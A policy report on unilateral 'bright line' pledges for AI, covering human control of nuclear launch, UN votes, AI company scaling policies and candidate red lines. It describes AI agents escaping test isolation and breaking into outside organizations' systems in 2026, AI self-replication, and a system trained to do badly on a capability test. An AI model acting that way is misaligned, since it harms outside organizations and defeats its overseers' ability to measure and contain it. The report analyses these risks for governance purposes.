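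AI is already in use close to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission of interpreting large streams of data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". He warns that a president with little time could receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms, and that people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment (automation bias).

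Suppose a warning system raises one serious false alarm every ten years, and the people who receive its alarms believe one false alarm in a hundred. They would then act on a false alarm about once in a thousand years. If they come to rely on the system and believe one in ten, they would act on one about once in a hundred years. The state has kept its pledge in both cases, because a human made every decision.

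The same arithmetic gives the best argument for allowing AI into warning systems. If it also cut serious false alarms to one every hundred years, the interval would return to a thousand years, and a system that improved warning without making people less vigilant would be safer than the old one. But nobody can be confident of such figures. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, points out that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary might also tamper with the training data, and the damage could stay hidden until a crisis.

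### Why no outsider can check it

A missile launched on a president's order looks the same from outside as one launched by software. A state could therefore break the pledge by installing a system that can act alone, and other states would learn of it only if the system fired or someone revealed it, perhaps years later. To check, inspectors would need access to some of the most secret software a government owns. Even then, technicians might be able to turn a system that recommends launches into one that orders them by changing a setting after the inspectors left.

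The Soviet system known as Perimeter shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a human controls a nuclear launch. Perimeter entered service in the 1980s and could pass launch orders to the missile forces if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers called it the "Dead Hand", and some believed it was fully automatic. By most later accounts, a small crew in a bunker had to approve the launch. The human-control pledge is about this difference, and outsiders had to rely on the recollections of former officers to learn whether the system needed human approval.

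A survey by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, summarized in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has historically released a great deal. American documents may reassure Chinese officials a little, but American officials have almost nothing comparable to read from China. The Arms Control Association says the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

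The pledge therefore depends on self-interest, which supports it strongly in normal times because leaders rarely want to give up control over the most important decision they could face. The temptation to give up that control would be greatest for a state that feared an enemy could kill its leaders or destroy its missiles before it could respond. Kimball warns that AI could increase this fear by helping states track one another's missiles and submarines. A government that used AI this way could keep its own pledge while making its rival more likely to regret having made the same one.

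### Why the nuclear states voted against it

Mexico took the issue to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming and "operationalizing" this, and to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they were carrying out those policies. It also took note of the Lima statement and called for "other similar explicit declarations".

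The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor, although five of the nine (the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan) had already made some version of the promise.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in an *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated the three governments' commitment to human control. According to RSIS, Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text left out other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons and overlooked differences in how nuclear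 states manage their systems and inform the public about them.

These objections are less inconsistent with the pledge than they look. The Lima statement covers one decision, while the Assembly's demand covers whole systems, from the sensors to the launch order. A government could sincerely keep that decision in human hands and still not want other states to have a say in how it builds its warning network. The Western powers have less of an excuse, because their 2022 promise already covered the actions that inform a decision. For them, the resolution mainly added a request to explain how they keep that promise, which would have given outsiders something to examine.

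Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote on nuclear command to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. This explanation better fits the American vote on a broader resolution about military AI. The United States supported such a resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked creating a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and Britain and France were not among the opponents. But both countries joined the United States in voting against the resolution on nuclear command, so Trump's approach to AI cannot fully explain that vote.

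### The treaty conference of 2026

All five recognized nuclear powers had said something in favor of human control by the time the 2026 NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, so the conference looked like a good place to turn their separate statements into a shared one. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report unusually broad support at first for including human control in the final document. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea backed versions of the language, and Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system.

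An early draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Elbahtimy (2026) compared the drafts in *One Day To Go* and found that the version the conference president circulated on 21 May replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Russia had objected that the language on human control was unnecessary, and InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. Because the conference decides by consensus, one state's objection was enough to block it.

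Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This may be true of Russia, which had described human control as a constant of its policy only weeks earlier. It is harder to believe of the United States, which repeated its own commitment that same month, and also because Russia was reportedly the only state to object. The deletion made no practical difference because the conference closed without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear program.

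Nuclear-armed India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). States without nuclear weapons also kept pressing. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news site, reported that in early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

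### Two pledges with opposite patterns of support

| | No destructive missile tests against satellites | Human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest statement | April 2022, United States | June 2022, Britain |
| States able to break it that have made it | 1 of the 4 that have destroyed satellites this way | 7 of the 9 with nuclear weapons |
| Other states that have made it | 37 | None, since only nuclear states can |
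| General Assembly vote | 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions |
| American vote | For | Against |
| Would outsiders see a breach? | Yes, from the debris | Probably not |

The human-control pledge has done far better at winning acceptance from rivals, which matters most for a bright line. China and the United States made it in the same words on the same day, and Russia has said something close. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

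The promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war may have spread so well because it requires so little. Each government could word the promise for itself, and none had to give up a weapon, a test or a project. Chinese officials probably already believed that the United States did not plan to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they would have learned little from the American statement. The 2022 anti-satellite test pledge would have required Russia, China and India to give up a kind of test they had done before, in words the United States had chosen, and all three refused.

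The pledge on nuclear use could still matter later. If an adviser proposed an automatic response system during a crisis, opponents inside the government could point out that the president had publicly ruled it out. The Lima statement also gives American and Chinese officials an agreed starting point if they decide to discuss warning systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, describes the UN resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments, and the same is true of the earlier pledges.

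### Broad principles for military AI

States have also tried to agree on principles for military AI in general. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023. The United States, China, France and Britain signed its closing statement, and the organizers excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The signatories saw a need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk, which China could accept because it did not rule anything out.

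At the same summit the United States offered a more specific set of 12 proposals, which became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. One was that states should design military AI to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. This is sound engineering advice but not a bright line, because any government can say it follows the advice and no other government can show that it doesn't.

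The first version of the declaration contained something close to a bright line. It asked states to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words the three Western powers used in 2022. Kimball notes that the current version omits this request and that American efforts to promote the principles have stalled under the second Trump administration.

The sentence reappeared in the Blueprint for Action at the next summit, held in South Korea in 2024. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Kimball credits the summits with important work but says that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support, and that their agenda, which ranges from innovation to autonomous weapons, leaves little room for the nuclear question. A specific promise within a general statement, like the one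 in the Blueprint, is easy to overlook and to drop at the next revision.

### Promises by AI companies

Companies have made unilateral pledges about the development of AI itself, where the temptation to break a promise is much stronger. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was a moratorium declared in advance, and it did not require competitors to agree.

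Anthropic dropped the promise in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the dangerous systems still arrive, and the careful company has less influence over how they do. A unilateral halt on anti-satellite missile tests is different, because each test a state gives up means less debris, whatever its rivals do.

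But the new condition removes the promise where it would have done the most good. Companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic has now said that it might not stop in that situation. A company with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk and may not need a pledge to make it do so. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, much as the Soviet government judged for itself whether the condition on its 1983 anti-satellite promise still held. The policy therefore gives rivals no more reason to slow down than they had before.

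Anthropic and OpenAI had already made such promises conditional on their competitors' conduct, treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic said in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI reserved a similar right in the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework.

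Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months. The human-control pledge has lasted more than four years, and an administration that rejects much of its predecessor's AI policy chose to repeat it. The obvious explanation is that a company that pauses could lose customers and investors, while a nuclear state gives up almost nothing by keeping a president in charge. But one company's reversal is weak evidence for a general rule, and a company can also change its policy with less public embarrassment than a government faces for going back on a statement made with a rival.

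In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should coordinate the pace of AI progress and that governments should cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that step, the news agency ANI reported.

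A leading rival answered this promise within days, which never happened with the pledge to pause. The promise is also easier to keep. It is easier to check too, because the evaluators can say whether they have desks and access. It does not stop either company from building anything. Its value is closer to that of the American seismologists whom Gorbachev admitted near the Soviet test site in 1986, who made it harder to lie about a test even though they could not stop one.

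A promise of access leaves open the terms that will determine how much the evaluators can do. They would need to see a company's most capable systems before release, including those it uses only internally. They would also need the right to publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission, and protection from dismissal for doing so. If a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, their presence would reassure the public but give it little information.

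## Drafting a line for strategic uses of AI

To draw a line for AI like the one the United States drew for anti-satellite missile tests, a state would first need a specific act to give up, and AI offers few good candidates. A missile strike on a satellite happens at a known moment and scatters fragments that other countries can count. Most ways a state might use AI to shift the balance of power are continuous and hidden, and often run on the same kind of computers that ordinary businesses use.

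### Why AI is harder than missiles

An intelligence service that uses AI to search foreign networks for weaknesses may run it every day and update it every few months. The activity doesn't turn from tolerable to dangerous on any particular day. A pledge against it would have to set a limit, and any limit would be open to the objection that Schelling raised to "some nuclears".

A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its own security can also help an attacker find flaws in someone else's. The World Economic Forum (2025) encountered this problem when it set out criteria for AI red lines, the usual term in this field for bright lines. It concluded that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because whether the advice works depends on what the user intends and already knows.

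Proving who carried out a cyberattack is also slow. In June 2017 the destructive software NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies billions of dollars. The American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia's military until February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, may make attackers harder to identify, because investigators have often relied on traces of human habit, such as an attacker's working hours or mistakes in a foreign language.

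Most breaches would leave nothing like a debris cloud. No agency could publish a count of the voters whom a machine had talked round.

### What outsiders can see anyway

Training the most powerful AI systems is hard to hide because it takes data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and neighbors complain about the noise. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump urged Americans not to shut such centers out, weeks after voters of both parties had shown their opposition to unchecked growth.

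But a building shows how much computing power a state has and very little about how the state uses it, and may not even show who the user is. Chinese customers can rent computing power in data centers outside China, and Washington tightened its rules on this on 16 November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. A copy of a trained model can also run on far fewer machines than were needed to train it. Visible data centers could therefore support a limit on the size of systems that anyone trains, but they do much less to support a limit on use.

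Investigators can also reconstruct incidents, and they had several to work on in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Before the end of August, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also published reports. A second case took much longer to come out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

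Outsiders learned who was behind both cases because the companies that owned the agents searched their own records and published what they found. A government that had lost control of a military agent would have the same kind of records and strong reasons to keep them secret.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to get governments to draw lines for AI is a public appeal that the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations launched at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its initial signatories were more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, and by July 2026 the campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed over 300. The appeal asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and the site suggests an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

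The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not specify any red lines. Its website gives examples but says the campaign endorses none of them in particular, because scientists and diplomats will have to settle the wording. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* made fun of this. The text was kept vague to attract signatures. An organizer, replying to readers of the online post that announced the call, explained that it also avoids the word "extinction" because most of the former leaders and organizations would not have signed if it were included.

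The campaign then held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up every time, from help with weapons of mass destruction to harm to children. The organizers see this as a sign of convergence, but people who agree that mass manipulation is dangerous can still disagree about where it begins. In late 2025 the Athens Roundtable used closed sessions to work on the harder task of finding measurable thresholds, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

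Governments have not met the campaign's timetable. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 23 November, weeks before the deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to create a framework for AI risks by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Two days later, a General Assembly committee approved a text on the UN's role in non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to it (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). A short ban on one dangerous act might win more support, as the missile-test resolution did, but it would start from a worse position than that resolution.

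The United States has also ruled out the kind of agreement the campaign wants. In the week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point in February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

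An American government with this view could still make a unilateral pledge, because a pledge gives no international body any control. The 2022 method is therefore worth trying on AI, even for people who would prefer a treaty.

### Four candidate lines

The table below assesses four acts against the five criteria that the destructive missile test mostly met. The first row shows the missile test for comparison.

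| Act | Clearly happens or does not | Others see it and who did it | Harms the state that does it | No innocent twin | Hard to go around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive missile test | Yes | Yes | Yes, through debris | Nearly | No |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command, power or hospitals | Mostly, if the line is an outage | The outage quickly, the attacker slowly | Gravely for nuclear command, sometimes for the rest | No, since faults and criminals also cause outages | No |
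| Weapon that selects people without human approval | Only if "approval" is clear | Hardly | Little | No, since the same drone can wait for approval | No |
| Covert AI influence on foreign voters | Only with added limits, such as dates | Sometimes, after long inquiry | Little | No, since real citizens post the same things | No |
| AI building successors without approval | No, since human involvement comes in degrees | Hardly | Possibly more than any other | No, since ordinary research uses AI too | No |

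### Cyberattacks on nuclear command, power and hospitals

A pledge could read: "We will not use computers to disrupt another country's hospitals, power supply or nuclear command, whether a person or an AI system directs the attack."

The last clause is needed because a pledge against AI-run attacks alone would be nearly useless. Engineers at a damaged power station could seldom tell whether a person or a program had chosen each step, and a state that was caught could say that a human had been in charge. It is better to forbid the attack whether or not AI is used. The Global Call's example has a different gap. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, so a state that used a carefully controlled agent against a rival's power grid could argue that it had complied.

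If a state sent an agent into a regional power grid only to map it, and the agent cut off the electricity by mistake, the state would still break the pledge, which covers outages regardless of motive. The utility and its customers would notice the outage at once, but intelligence agencies and security companies would have to work out whose agent caused it.

States have already tried something close to this. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks in violation of international law, and the General Assembly endorsed their report that December. In the same month hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. The United States did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible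 until October 2020, almost five years later, and enforcement that is so slow and only on paper does not deter much.

Nuclear command deserves a separate pledge. An officer who finds a foreign AI agent in the network that carries launch orders cannot tell whether it was put there to eavesdrop or to cut the connection, and might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The state that planted it would therefore be raising the risk of a nuclear strike on itself. This is the closest parallel to the debris from anti-satellite tests, which can also damage the tester's own satellites. But the victim would probably keep the discovery secret, so other states could not judge whether the pledge was being kept. The pledge would work better between two nuclear rivals who can complain to each other in private than as a worldwide campaign.

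### Weapons that select people

For weapons, the pledge could read: "We will not use a weapon that selects people as targets and attacks them before a human has approved each target."

A drone might lose radio contact on its way to an approved target and attack another soldier its software mistook for the target. That would break the pledge, but only the army that sent the drone could be sure of it, from its own records. The people under attack would see an ordinary drone strike. Wreckage might show whether the drone carried a radio, but not whether anyone had used it to approve a target.

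The word "approved" is the pledge's weak point. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers choosing bombing targets in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system proposed. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of the system. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift and still comply with the pledge. American policy is looser than the pledge, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise without approving each target.

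Support for some kind of limit is broad. According to the legal commentary newsletter Legal AF (2026), in *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*, a General Assembly committee backed a text on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5 in November 2026, but a conference in Geneva the same month ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Companies might be better watchdogs than other governments because a supplier knows what its customer has asked for, although a military with its own engineers can do without an outside supplier. In early 2026, according to the Global Call's site, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American military.

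### Covert influence on foreign voters

A pledge not to "manipulate foreign elections with AI" would fail because every government thinks its own messages are information, not manipulation. The Global Call's example is defined more strictly but is hard to apply. It covers systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. An accuser would have to prove both conditions, and ten thousand fake accounts that were no more persuasive than human experts would fall outside it.

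A date and a false identity are easier to recognize than manipulation, so a state could pledge, "In the 90 days before another country's national election, we will not run accounts that pose as its citizens, by AI or by hand."

Under this wording, a government's contractor would break the pledge by running accounts that pose as local voters and complain about fuel prices two months before the vote, even if the accounts never mention a party. The drawback of this bright line is that it would allow the same accounts on day 91. The wording would also permit deception on other subjects. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit Chinese vaccines.

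Social media platforms and AI companies would be most likely to notice a breach. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had cut off five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience through its tools. But AI companies can't see what a state does with a downloaded model on its own machines, and a government that runs a campaign through contractors can deny involvement.

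This line would also be harder to keep than the missile pledge, because fake accounts do little damage to the state that runs them. A state would hold back in the hope that its rivals would too, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where announcements do not help.

### AI systems that build their successors

The Global Call's example would prohibit AI systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing, goes a little further and would require human assistance as well as approval. The assistance requirement matters because a person who has to help build an AI system's successor must at least know something about it.

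Human approval alone is a weak line, as one reply to the Global Call showed. The commenter pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, and that a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's decisions might hardly slow it down. The commenter suggested drawing the line at a measured level of capability, such as how well AI agents run small businesses or manage software projects over long periods. A score is easier to check than how carefully a person reviews decisions. But the parties would have to agree on a number, and a developer could train a system to do badly on the test.

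Self-replication by AI systems would make a better line than self-improvement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. A system either copies itself to a stranger's computer or does not, but self-improvement is a matter of degree, so it is much less clear whether a system that does 60 percent of the work on the next model has crossed the line.

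A usable pledge would have to tie the approval to one event: "We will not allow an AI system to start training a more capable successor unless a named person has approved that successor." An automated research system would break this pledge if it began such a run under a general approval that a manager had signed months earlier. Only the company's staff, or outside evaluators working inside the company, could detect the violation. Satellite images might show that the data center was running, but not who had approved the run.

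### A pledge about tests on live systems

The United States avoided most of these difficulties in 2022 by giving up one harmful way of testing the weapon rather than the weapon itself. A government could do the same with AI agents that break into computers. This draft pledge was written for this report and is modeled on the 2022 pledge: "We will not test offensive AI agents, or allow companies under our jurisdiction to test them, where they can reach computer systems whose owners have not agreed to take part."

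| Words | What they forbid | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| "Test" | Trials of what an agent can do, including trials that go wrong | Real operations against a rival |
| "Offensive AI agents" | Testing software that plans and carries out break-ins on its own | Testing virus scanners and ordinary chatbots |
| "Allow companies" | Private tests as well as military ones | Tests in countries that have not made the pledge |
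| "Can reach" | Any test with an open route to the outside, even if the agent never uses it | Tests on isolated copies of real networks |
| "Have not agreed" | Tests that expose strangers' systems | Tests that a bank orders on its own network |

Testing on an isolated copy of a network is like testing an anti-satellite missile by flying it past its target without hitting it. In both cases, the tester learns most of what it wants to know without harming anyone else. Because the pledge would leave the capability intact, a government might accept it, and critics of the pledge would call it too easy.

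The hardest word to define is "reach". If the pledge forbade only tests in which an agent actually enters an outside system, a reckless but lucky tester would never break it. If it forbade every test with an open route to such a system, outsiders could not see most breaches. The state could combine the two by forbidding open routes and declaring that any entry into an outside system during a test proves that a route was open. It could then no longer excuse an intrusion as an accident. The companies in the 2026 cases had believed that their agents were isolated, so such a rule alone would not have stopped the intrusions. But it would have made failed isolation a broken promise rather than an engineering mistake, and given the testers a stronger reason to check the isolation first.

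Unauthorized entry into someone else's system is also the closest equivalent in this field to the debris from an anti-satellite test. The owner may detect it and has good reason to complain. The harm spreads across borders, so the tester's own country is also at risk. NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

The pledge does worse at separating violations from acts that look the same. An agent that has escaped from a test may look like a criminal's agent or a deliberate attack by a state, and the pledge covers neither. A state caught inside a foreign bank could claim that the intrusion was not a test, but that would mean admitting to an attack, which is worse than admitting to a failed test. The state would more likely deny involvement, and investigators would then face the usual delay in proving who was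 responsible. Substitution is as easy as it was in space, because the state can still attack rivals with agents that it tested in isolation.

Private companies pose a problem that the 2022 pledge did not have. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its private firms do in space. No general treaty does the same for AI, and the agents that got loose in 2026 belonged to companies. A government would need a domestic law or a license condition to keep this promise. Governments have some reason to think the industry could tolerate such restrictions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

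Whether rivals would follow depends on how much they value live tests. A copy of a network lacks the odd machines and careless users of the real one, so an attacker would learn more from a test on a foreign power grid than from a test on a copy at home. A state that wants that knowledge will not give up live tests because another state has. The pledge has a better chance with governments that worry mainly about accidents, and there should be more of them since the 2026 cases.

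### Objections to drawing any line

Skeptics object that only honest parties keep a pledge. Their best example is the Soviet biological weapons program, which a commenter raised against the Global Call, an appeal that cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. An organizer conceded the difficulty and said it was why the appeal mentions verification. The objection is strong against the lines on autonomous weapons and on successors, because an honest state could fall behind a dishonest one in both. It is weaker against the live-system pledge. The companies behind the 2026 intrusions apparently did not want to attack the organizations affected, so a rule followed only by well-meaning developers would still have addressed the harm. An honest state also gives up little by testing in isolation.

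AI may also change faster than anyone can define it. Several companies have set their own danger thresholds, but *AI red lines*, a research agenda, calls many of these weak or vague, so that a developer can reinterpret a rule to let its next model through. The OECD site's post recommends marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the gray area between them case by case. That is sensible for a regulator with years to do it. A drafter in a hurry can choose words that do not depend on what AI can do. For example, "systems whose owners have not agreed" will mean the same thing in ten years, while the meaning of "better than human experts" or "significantly improving" will change with each new model.

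The post also says that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a given line, because nobody understands well enough how these models work inside and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. A government therefore cannot honestly promise that an AI system will never break into a hospital, but it can promise not to test one where a hospital is within reach.

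The most important objection is that a weak line makes people feel safe. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is secretly breaking a pledge every year, and that each year of cheating has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. After one year without a detected violation, its estimate should fall only to about 28 percent, because 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28. After five such years, it should still be about 20 percent. If the pledge covered destructive missile tests, which others would detect 99 percent of the time, one such year would lower the estimate to below 0.5 percent.

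In the first case, a minister who took five quiet years as proof of compliance would be wrong one time in five. A lack of reported violations is weak evidence when violations are hard to detect, so a government should not spend less on protecting its hospitals because a rival has promised not to attack them. Choosing a line whose violations are easier to detect would make the evidence stronger. If a reporting rule or a foreign inspector raised the yearly chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, five quiet years would cut the estimated chance that the rival was breaking its promise from 30 percent to a little over 1 percent.

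### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI moved up the agenda each time. After the September meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The Chinese text is almost identical but calls it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides were to exchange views again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

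On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he described the agreement in three ways that would have very different effects (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

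| Bessent's description | An air-defense gun fires on its own | A general orders an offensive in which machines choose every target |
|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Forbidden | Forbidden, if choosing a target is a decision |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed |

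The broadest wording would outlaw defensive guns that several navies have used for decades, so neither government can have meant it literally. The narrowest requires only that a person start the operation. "Major" is a matter of degree, so governments could dispute what it covers. The earlier agreement between Biden and Xi in Lima avoided this problem by applying only to nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

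China has been less specific. Its summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent's interview is weak evidence of a shared line until both governments publish the same wording. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without saying what they would contain.

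Neither country has slowed down in the meantime. Days before the summit, the United States put new limits on Chinese access to AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the threats to the improved relations. At the end of September, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgment in the American military, but Congress has not passed them.

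The incident channel may prove more useful than the statement about military decisions, and the live-system pledge would fit it well. If Chinese engineers found an American agent in a bank's network, a prompt call explaining, with supporting records, that a test had gone wrong could keep them from treating the intrusion as an attack. Washington and Moscow made a comparable arrangement in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement described the event that required a call, but the sentences that set up the AI channel in September do not. Trump and Xi's next chance to supply a definition is the G20 summit in Miami in December.
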